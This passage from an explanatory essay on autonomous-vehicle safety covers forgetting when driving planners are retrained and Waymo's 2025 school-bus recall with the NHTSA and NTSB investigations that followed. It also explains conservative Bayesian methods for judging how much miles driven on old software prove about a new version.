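On this estimate, EvoEye lost about a sixth of the 607 frames it used to catch. The two other methods lost more than they gained, although they had also kept all the old data. Some of the lost frames were probably so close to the threshold that any retraining would have tipped them one way or the other. A crash also has dozens of unsafe frames, so missing a few need not mean missing the crash. Still, the rise of 93 in the average is the net result of about 300 changes.

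Driving software shows the same pattern. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took two planners that had learned from recorded driving and trained them further on seven groups of scenes, one after another, then tested each version in simulation. For one planner they made 576 comparisons, each between the version that had just learned a group and the final version. In 116 a scenario went from pass to fail, and in 117 from fail to pass, so the average hardly changed.

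Engineers have three usual safeguards against forgetting:

- Keeping old data and mixing it into each new round of training, called replay.
- Freezing most of the network and training only small added parts, called adapters.
- Keeping a regression suite, a fixed collection of earlier cases that every new version must still pass.

Li and colleagues were surprised to find that freezing the network did not by itself protect their second planner, which started with a driving score of 0.823 out of 1. With a frozen network and adapters, it ended at 0.318 and failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had passed. Retraining all the weights did less harm, with a final score of 0.538. When replay was added to the frozen network and adapters, the planner ended at 0.828 and failed one of those scenarios. Nearly all the damage came from a single group of scenes, and when that group came first instead of last,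 later training repaired most of it. Across the 24 main runs, no update made either planner measurably better in simulation than the version already in service.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing worked better than full retraining for adapting general models of images and text to driving. One adapted model overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original version had recognised. On 1,000 rare scenes, a fully retrained model kept 64% of its original ability to notice important objects, while a frozen model with added specialist modules kept 79%.

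Replay is limited because someone has to choose which examples to keep. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) replayed selected old examples to software that predicts other drivers' paths. This cut forgetting by 22.7% on average, so most of it remained. Protecting old abilities too strictly also limits new learning. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a method that restrains changes to important weights. The method preserved general driving well but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method in the comparison.

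Regression suites catch failures that the other two safeguards miss, but engineers have to allow some new failures when they use them. Li and colleagues found that two training runs that differed only in their random numbers disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios, so an engineer who rejected every update with a new failure would reject nearly all of them. Engineers who allow a few failures still have to check that none involves a serious danger, such as a child behind a parked van.

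A monitor like EvoEye also has to relearn when the driving system changes. FusionMonitor learned what Apollo's messages look like before a crash, and a new version of Apollo will send somewhat different ones. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar case, in which drift detectors agreed that the data had changed about ten minutes after a real software update. The researchers then retrained the anomaly detector on 60% new and 40% old data, and its F1 was 0.65 on the new data and 0.69 on the old. EvoEye's evaluation would be more convincing if it also reported F1 on both new and old data.

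### Twenty settings on a highway, ten at a junction

EvoEye finds blind spots only within the scenarios that people gave it. The highway scenario has 20 adjustable settings, such as the vehicles' speeds and the moment one of them cuts in, and the junction scenario has 10. The search can discover a dangerous combination of settings that nobody had thought of, but it cannot add a pedestrian, a flood or a closed lane, which neither scenario contains. The monitor also predicts only collisions, so, like Simplex, it does not cover faults such as entering a closed lane.

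Cheng, Briand and Xie tested one driving system in one simulator, not on a road. On a road, the loop would lose the correct answers it depends on. In their experiment the monitor raised flags but did not brake, so the simulator could show whether a crash followed. If a real car brakes after a flag and nothing happens, the monitor may have prevented a crash or raised a false alarm, and the recording doesn't show which. Engineers could run the monitor silently, as Tesla does with new versions of its network, but they would wait a very long time for crashes. Or they could replay the scene in simulation without the braking, if they trust the simulated drivers.

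## Waymo's school bus recall: whether a software update fixed the fault

EvoEye learns in a simulator because real roads rarely show whether a car's software made the right choice. In Austin, Texas, however, school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally while children get on or off, and in autumn 2025 these recordings gave Waymo an unusually clear list of its cars' mistakes. Waymo updated the software in its driverless cars and filed a recall. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

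When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait until the bus starts moving again or turns off its signals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release that most of the fleet runs by mid-September. |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. |
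| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first investigation. |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent software change. |
| 5–17 November | The change reaches all driverless cars. |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 for 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker's wrong answer. |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation. |
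| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006. |

### One video from Atlanta

The Atlanta car came out of a side street beside the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop sign. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway that its car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there.

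NHTSA had only this one media report when it opened its investigation. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

The video also prompted Austin's school district to check its own recordings. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car stopped for a student and then drove on while the student was still in the road.

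### Getting out of the bus's way

Waymo programs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. In its recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo traces the fault to the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

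Waymo gives no example, but the software may have predicted that the stopped bus was about to pull out. The fault came from combining the new prediction method, which was presumably better on average, with staying out of a bus's way, which is sensible at an ordinary bus stop.

Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, so these encounters are hardly part of the long tail. Under ISO 21448, developers should at least preserve the set of scenarios they know to be safe. This release removed a common scenario from that set, and Waymo did not know until its cars began passing buses.

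Waymo points out that none of these incidents led to a collision and that the cars' sensors could still detect children while passing a bus. But detecting a child does not always prevent a collision. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a girl on her way to school ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but still hit her. She had minor injuries. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph. A stopped bus hides children much as that SUV did, and the law makes drivers wait so that children's safety does not depend on a car braking in time.

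### How an update reaches the cars

Engineers usually begin a repair by replaying a recording of the failure in simulation with the faulty software, to check that the simulated car makes the same mistake. Then they change the software and replay the recording again. With Waymo's change, a car would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The update also included other improvements to driving around school buses.

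Engineers then run regression tests to check whether the change has broken anything else. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of Waymo's tests. Engineers run the new software through simulated scenarios, score each for collisions and serious injuries, and compare the totals with fixed acceptance criteria. They also repeat some scenarios on a test track to check the simulator.

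In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), described the company's approval process. He said Waymo applies 12 methods, whose leaders report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board of three executives. Peña said Waymo issues no software update without this review. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that the company delays a change if its analysis reveals critical issues.

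Finally, the company sends the software to the fleet over the air in stages and monitors the cars that have it. The school bus update went out as a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. It reached the first cars six days after the safety committee's decision and the last cars 12 days later.

If Peña's description of the review also held in August, the faulty release passed that review. A test that scores only collisions and injuries would not have caught the fault. Waymo's other methods may check whether the car follows traffic rules, but evidently none caught this fault.

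A staged rollout can also miss a fault of this kind. Suppose the fleet encounters 3,000 stopped school buses a week and the new software wrongly passes one in 1,000. If all the cars have the software, the fleet averages three violations a week, and someone will soon notice. If only 5% have it, those cars encounter 150 buses a week, and the chance of even one violation in four weeks is about 45%. Waymo's August release took nearly four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first violation that Waymo traces to it came about a week later.

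The small number of failures also makes the repair hard to test. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault. Even if engineers had recordings of all 12 incidents and the new software handled each one correctly, RAND's formula for a test without failures would give 95% confidence only that the software fails in fewer than about 22% of similar encounters. Any variations the engineers simulate will resemble the original 12.

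### Violations the diagnosis did not cover

Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so Waymo's 12 citations leave at least seven unexplained. The district's count goes back to the first week of school in August, before most of the fleet had the new release. Atlanta's nine violations date from May 2025 onwards, according to Blad. Some of the violations therefore probably had a cause other than the new release.

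The videos also show different failures. NewsNation reports that some cars did not stop for the bus, while others drove past one stop sign and halted beside the bus before passing the second. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like an ordinary stop sign. The recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on, so correcting that behaviour would not fix a car that never slowed down.

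Peña told senators that Waymo and the district began collecting data on the buses' light patterns in different conditions after the update, CBS News reported. This suggests that engineers also suspected the cars were failing to recognise the signals. If so, the original diagnosis was correct but incomplete.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has published a detailed account of one violation after the update, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a four-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop signs out. An empty Waymo travelling east was the first vehicle to stop.

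Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and a fourth car passed. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its signs were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

The November update could not have prevented this, because the Waymo had stopped and was waiting when remote staff gave it the wrong answer. Waymo has told a senator that its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This car accepted the suggestion even though its own software had detected enough to make it stop.

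The NTSB has not explained the worker's mistake. The question's wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Waymo could ask a second worker to confirm each answer, but both would see the same images, so anything that misled one could mislead the other.

A simpler safeguard is to make the car wait until the bus moves or clearly switches off its signals. Most stops are short, so this would cause little delay, and remote staff would have to help only if a bus stood there for a long time. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo made its cars rely less on human confirmation because the answers came too slowly, but at a school bus a wrong answer is worse than a delay.

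### Counting incidents before and after

On 20 November, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo that five violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

Those five violations do not show that the update failed. The latest was on 14 November, three days before the update reached the last cars, so all five cars may still have had the old software. But Waymo reassured the district too early, on the first day of a 12-day rollout.

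The violations after the complete rollout are better evidence of whether the update worked. By late January, Austin's count had reached 23 or 24, including four or five after the rollout. Excluding holidays, that period contained about six and a half school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about ten. If the rate had not changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The update probably reduced violations, but it did not end them.

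When NHTSA opened the query in November 2026, it said that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency wants to assess the remedy and find the causes of the later incidents.

Most incidents could have come after the update even if it made them much rarer, because Waymo's cars drove far more miles afterwards. They drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and more than 100 million from then until the end of June 2026. If there had been 20 incidents in the earlier period and 30 in the later one, 60% would have followed the update, but the rate per mile would have fallen by about three quarters. NHTSA has not published the actual counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the rate changed.

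Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour significantly and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). About 20 school weeks passed between then and the announcement of the query. If the cars encountered 2,000 school buses a week, RAND's formula would put the violation rate below about one in 13,000 encounters with 95% confidence. That would be impressive if every violation led to a citation, but many buses may not have cameras, and the first incident that Waymo traces to the August release did not lead to one.

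NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The incidents after the update may all have occurred by March, and later software changes may have stopped them. If so, the repair took about four months longer than the recall filing suggests.

### Whether to pause, and how often to update

In its November letter, the district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the software fix was sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In the later flood and freeway cases, by contrast, the company restricted its cars before it had a fix.

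On the day of the demand, Waymo had little evidence for its confidence in the update. The full fleet had been running it for three school days, and the old software would have had about a 40% chance of going that long without a violation in Austin. A pause would have been easy to define, since school hours are known in advance, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day.

The best argument against a pause is that people would have taken rides with human drivers instead. Peña told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that Waymo's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Data from Austin's cameras allow a partial test of this claim. NewsNation reports that Waymo received 19 of the more than 6,700 citations in the district from August, or about one in 350. Its cars were therefore safer than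 average only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses. Waymo's recall filing says the safety board looked at human violation rates but does not give them.

Fines also affect a fleet differently than they affect human drivers. Hafezizadeh says annual violations in Austin fell from 10,000–12,000 to just over 7,000, and attributes the decline to fewer repeat offenders. A ticket may make a person drive more carefully, but ticketing one Waymo changes nothing until engineers change the software, which then improves the whole fleet at once.

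This makes a fast update valuable, but a company that changes its software more often has more chances to introduce a fault. If engineers make 100 changes a year and one in 100 causes a serious fault, they will cause one such fault a year on average, whether they release the changes weekly or quarterly. Weekly releases are then better because engineers searching for the cause have about two changes to examine instead of 25, and repairs reach the cars sooner.

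The calculation changes if a weekly schedule leaves too little time for testing. If three changes in 100 then caused a fault, and each fault lasted eight weeks, the cars would drive with a serious fault for up to 24 weeks a year instead of eight. The school bus fault lasted eight weeks from its first known incident to the end of the rollout. Interactions such as the one between bus priority and the new predictions are especially hard to find in a hurry. Each release also makes earlier miles weaker evidence about the current software.

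The best compromise seems to be to release ordinary improvements on a slower schedule and use hotfixes for dangerous faults. This works only if the company tests each hotfix thoroughly and keeps it small, so that any new problem is easy to trace. Waymo's hotfix combined the repair with other changes to how its cars behave around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which changes helped.

### A recall form designed for parts

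American recall law dates from a time when a defect was usually a faulty part, such as a brake hose. The manufacturer reports the defect to NHTSA, notifies owners and dealers, and replaces the part for free. Waymo had to describe its software on a form with fields for a part number, production dates, the component's supplier, and a plan for reimbursing owners.

In the recall filing, Waymo entered "N/A" for the part number and gave the dates of the faulty releases as production dates. It had no dealers or owners to notify, because it owns all the cars. Every affected car had received the update more than three weeks before the filing. By contrast, Waymo filed its 2026 flood recall before a final remedy existed.

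NHTSA nevertheless wanted a recall. On 24 November 2025, Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had developed a suitable software fix and, if so, whether it planned to "file a recall for the fix". Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later, and the company called it voluntary. According to The Washington Times, Peña said that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

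Waymo filed the recall after the repair, but the filing still put the cause and the dates on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check. Otherwise, a company could repair a dangerous fault overnight without outsiders ever learning about it.

NHTSA is adapting its questions to software that keeps changing. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it demanded that Waymo provide the exact software version for every incident, all related changes since March 2020, and any changes the company might introduce in the next 120 days. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate. One question, about whether the modified component can be interchanged with earlier versions, still seems to have been written for hardware. A company that does not answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

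The query opened in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles and will test how well this system works for driving software. Two weeks earlier, NHTSA had opened a similar query after some Ford Maverick owners reported that their rear-view cameras still froze after a recall. Ford's remedy was also a software update, but dealers installed it on individual trucks, so investigators can examine an updated truck whose camera still freezes.

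Waymo's recall covers only software released from 20 August up to the update of 5 November 2025. The cars that passed school buses in January 2026 had newer software, which may have had the original fault, a different one, or no fault beyond relying on a remote worker. NHTSA will have to decide whether the remedy was inadequate or whether Waymo should have filed another recall. It may also be investigating software that Waymo has since replaced several times.

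Peña requested four changes to federal law in the Senate testimony, none of which concerned recalls. The query was still open at the start of December 2026, and the NTSB's investigation was expected to end between January and March 2027.

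## Conservative Bayesian inference: what old miles prove about new software

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles when the company issued the release that made some of them pass stopped school buses. Old miles are hard to use as evidence about new software. If every update makes a new system, the count returns to zero each time. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes this view, arguing that a low accident count loses its value as evidence as soon as the code changes. On that view, Waymo's fleet, which drives almost 4 million miles a week, would need about 16 months on unchanged software to complete the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated.

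If no software update counts as creating a new system, the fleet's total mileage keeps growing and can hide new faults. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death and then gets a release ten times as deadly as human drivers. There is a 65% chance that nobody dies in the next 4 million miles, and the fleet's record will then look better than it did before the release.

Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot prove very high reliability. He has since worked with Xingyu Zhao and others on an approach in which miles driven with old software count as evidence about new software, but for less than miles driven with the new version.

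### What the assessor believes beforehand

RAND's 95% confidence means that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would rarely pass the test, not that the cars are 95% likely to be safe. Bayesian inference does give a probability that the cars are safe, but it needs a prior, which is the probability an assessor assigns to each hypothesis about the car before considering its record. The assessor multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of the observed record under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

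Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a fleet's cars are 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that they are just as deadly, so the odds are 9 to 1. The fleet then drives 69 million miles without a death. The probability of that is 99% if the cars are safer and 47% if they are as deadly as human drivers. The odds therefore rise to about 19 to 1, which is a 95% chance that the cars are safer.

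A complete prior has to cover every possible death rate, and nobody knows enough to specify all of it. Assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the record contains few or no deaths, that arbitrary choice can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to cars. With this method, the assessor states only what the engineering evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the death rate is no higher than some goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim being assessed.

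For a record without deaths, the worst prior has just two points, as in the example. The 90% sits exactly at the goal, the least impressive rate that the belief allows. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, because much deadlier cars would probably have killed someone already. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal, p the human death rate and C the confidence required. The number of miles is then

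n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

With RAND's human rate, a goal 100 times lower and C = 95%, the formula gives these distances.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed to show they are no deadlier than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues report the 10% and 90% cases. The 50% row nearly matches RAND's 275 million miles, so in this example RAND's test is about as demanding as a Bayesian test that starts from even odds. In every row, each 69 million miles without a death roughly doubles the odds, so the saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from what the engineers can show before the car reaches the road. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim better than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

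### What a death does to the calculation

RAND's test for a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles, over which the cars would be expected to cause 43 deaths. Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles a fleet with 43 deaths must have driven to support the same claim. Two standard Bayesian priors give about 6.4 billion. The conservative method, with the same 90% belief as before, gives 79 billion, 12 to 16 times the other estimates.

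The assessor was 90% sure that the cars would kill no more than one person per 9 billion miles, and 43 deaths in 5 billion miles contradict that. The stated belief also doesn't mention cars that are merely good, so the worst prior gives them no probability at all. It places the 90% where 43 deaths are hardest to explain, at the lowest death rate that any car could have. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per 10^15 miles, to allow for events such as a burst tyre on a motorway. With f for the floor and k for the number of deaths, the distance becomes

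n = (k × ln(p / f) + ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)]) / p

where p is now the limit the testers want to demonstrate. Nobody can measure the floor, since Americans would need more than 300 years to drive 10^15 miles. Yet raising it to one death per 10^12 miles cuts the requirement from 79 billion miles to 45 billion.

A single death raises the distance needed to support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in RAND's calculation. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that blames the death on bad luck, keeps its prior belief and asks to continue testing. A regulator would do better to ask whether the 90% prior belief was ever justified.

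### Confidence that the new version is no worse

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a car whose software changes. Version A has driven *a* miles without a death and version B has driven *b*. The assessor now needs a second belief, held with probability φ, that B's death rate is no higher than A's. Regulators already use looser forms of this idea. European railways assess whether a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and American medical device rules use the term "substantial equivalence".

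The worst prior now has three points:

- Both versions exactly meet the goal, with probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both are slightly deadlier than human drivers, with probability 1 − θ.
- A is almost perfect and B is slightly deadlier than human drivers, with probability 1 − φ.

Writing G for φ + θ − 1, the confidence that B is no deadlier than human drivers is

C = Ge^(−ε(a+b)) / [Ge^(−ε(a+b)) + (1 − θ)e^(−p(a+b)) + (1 − φ)e^(−pb)]

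The last term represents the possibility that the update ruined a good car. It doesn't contain a, so old miles can never reduce that doubt. If A has driven 69 million miles and θ is 90%, B needs the following distances for 95% confidence.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
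| 80% | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues consider the cases of 100%, 99% and 80%, and put the requirement at 80% at around 170 million miles. One percentage point of doubt adds about five weeks of driving for Waymo's fleet, so a company with weekly releases would never catch up. At 80%, B would need at least about 160 million miles, however many old miles there were.

At 95% or less, B needs more miles than A did with no earlier record to draw on. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor of A started with a 90% belief that it had met the goal, whereas the assessor of B has only a comparison with A. The assessor should therefore keep the old record and add any engineering evidence about B itself.

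With φ at 99%, B needs no new miles if A has driven between roughly 93 million and 14 billion miles without a death. Beyond 14 billion, B needs new miles again, because a car that only just met the goal would probably have killed someone by then. A's clean record therefore suggests that A is almost perfect, and the only point in the prior with an almost perfect A also has a bad B. Zhao and colleagues call this case "too good to be true". No driverless fleet has driven anywhere near 14 billion miles, but the effect shows how far worst-case conclusions can differ from ordinary judgement.

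### Where 99% could come from

An engineer can change a few lines of conventional software and show that the rest behaves as before, but has no such assurance after retraining a neural network. Li and colleagues found this with the planner that lost about as many scenarios as it gained. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing each version in simulation before release, building libraries of regression tests and restricting how the network may learn. They say a sound argument that every update makes a car more reliable is "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

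A company might instead point to a record of steady improvement. The 2019 paper fitted eight statistical models of software improvement to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars, which included 528 disengagements (occasions when a human took over). After correcting the models for their past errors, the researchers estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. This estimate helps a company plan its testing but is poor evidence of safety. The latest update may have broken the trend, and the models cannot reflect this until the next failure. The count also depends on the safety drivers, who may trust a better car more and intervene less readily when it goes wrong.

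To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 of its updates makes the car worse, a company would need 299 harmless updates in a row, or nearly six years of weekly releases. It would also have to know that none of them raised the death rate, which takes the hundreds of millions of miles that the argument was meant to avoid. An increase in injury crashes is easier to detect. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out after the whole fleet had run it for about a month.

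The most promising basis for confidence is a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, like the verified controller in Simplex, which engineers can leave unchanged when they retrain everything else. But as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network will fail in different situations, so the unchanged subsystem will have to handle new problems. An emergency brake also would not have kept Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

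*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the accident rate of a simulated car that moves among eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is fast or slow, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The rates of moving between states come from recordings of human driving, and tests of the perception software can show how often and for how long it overlooks a hazard. After updating that software, engineers could enter new test results and recalculate the accident rate without waiting for accidents. But the model includes only hazards that call for braking, and it has no rate for a hazard that nobody has recorded.

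### How far ahead a clean record reaches

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how likely it is that nothing will go wrong over the next stretch of driving. This more modest question suits a company that releases a system to a few cars first.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let u be the chance that a faulty version would have got through the miles already driven. The chance of getting safely through a further stretch r times as long is at least the smallest value, over all u between 0 and 1, of

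(0.9 + 0.1u^(1+r)) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

This chance is 97% for a stretch as long as the record so far and 94% for one five times as long. An observer with no prior opinion, using Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 rule, would put the same chances at 50% and 17%.

Bishop and colleagues call the distance over which the risk stays acceptable the "confidence horizon". Each safe mile extends it, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner, so the company has to control how fast it adds cars. The weak point of the argument is the belief that the software is fault-free. That belief may be reasonable for a self-moving factory crane, one of their easy cases, but 90% confidence in it would be hard to defend for a car that learned to drive on city streets.

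### What a failure log leaves out

These calculations all start from a count of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an incomplete record can mislead even a cautious assessor. Their example is a runtime monitor that allows or blocks each action the driving software proposes. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe action or by allowing a dangerous one, and a log may record a failure without recording which kind it was.

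If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. But if the monitor makes one mistake after 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who doesn't know the type of mistake needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows the type needs about 10 trillion. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock, would take about four days to make 10 billion decisions and more than ten years to make 10 trillion.

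The better-informed assessor has good reason to worry more. A good monitor might sometimes block safe actions but would almost never allow a dangerous one, so a single dangerous action allowed suggests that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes that mistake, one instance reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it. An assessor who knows only that something failed can't make this inference and ends up too confident. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest.

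They chose their numbers for illustration and did not convert them into crash rates. They also assume that every recorded label is correct, which is optimistic because it is hard to tell a prevented crash from a false alarm.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that failures are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about it, a growing record of failure-free miles first raises the worst-case confidence and eventually lowers it towards zero. A car that stays in easy conditions can go a very long way without failing, whatever its faults. Their results hold only between significant software updates or changes of environment, so even with better logs, the assessor still needs a belief about what an update did.

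### Miles from another season or another city

Moving a fleet to another city raises the same problem as updating its software, and Zhao and colleagues' formula works equally well if A and B are two cities. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and ask how safe it is there in summer with the same software. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that the car is no less safe in summer.

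The claim is that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure is worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds almost nothing. In the example with two software versions, the old evidence could look worse than useless. That never happens here, because the assessor also holds a direct belief about the summer. The method helps far less in the other direction, because a company that has driven only in warm cities has no basis for 90% confidence that snow is no worse. The researchers leave software updates to later work.

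Insurers need an answer even when the evidence is thin, because they have to set a price before the first car arrives. Actuaries have long used credibility weighting, which mixes a group's own record with the average of all groups:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, with Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the group's mileage, and K is larger when chance accounts for more of the differences between groups. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight. The rates below are per million miles and include every crash reported to NHTSA, however minor and whoever caused it.

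| City | Miles | Own rate | Weight Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

A new city has no miles, so this formula assigns it the average. Jang's fuller model gives more weight to similar cities, using a neural network that learns similarity from road layouts, population and crashes by human drivers. In this model, Boston is most similar to San Francisco and Denver to Austin. The model forecasts 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3.

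That forecast is lower than the rate in any city where Waymo drives, apparently because the formula for new cities leaves out the software version. Jang's model has a term for each version, and the term for the main one multiplies the crash rate by about six. Including it would put Boston near 7, about the same as San Francisco.

The public data are also too coarse for the version terms to capture most software updates, because they distinguish only three versions and one of those labels covers about 99% of the crashes. In a test that predicted each of the four cities from the other three, the similarity measure did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to show an advantage.

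An insurer can tolerate such errors better than a regulator can, because a price that is too low in Boston may be offset by one that is too high in Denver. But people in Boston are no safer because Denver's cars are safer than expected, so safety assessors prefer a worst-case estimate to a best guess.

### The case against worst cases

Much of the criticism concerns the prior. The figure of 69 million miles holds only if the assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the cars are twice as safe, the requirement rises to 137 million miles, and at 20% safer it is 343 million, more than RAND's figure. A company has an incentive to state the strongest belief it can get away with. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues wrote that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from automated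 cars was an unsolved problem.

The worst case can also require more evidence than any company could collect, such as 79 billion miles, partly because of a floor that nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for judging whether the death rate is below a limit gives optimistic estimates of the expected death rate, so assessors have to redo the mathematics for each question.

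In an online discussion in December 2025, Strigini accepted Koopman's objection that cars and roads keep changing, but said such calculations are still useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. Strigini also conceded that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

I find the method most useful for exposing φ, the confidence that an update did no harm, which companies rarely state.

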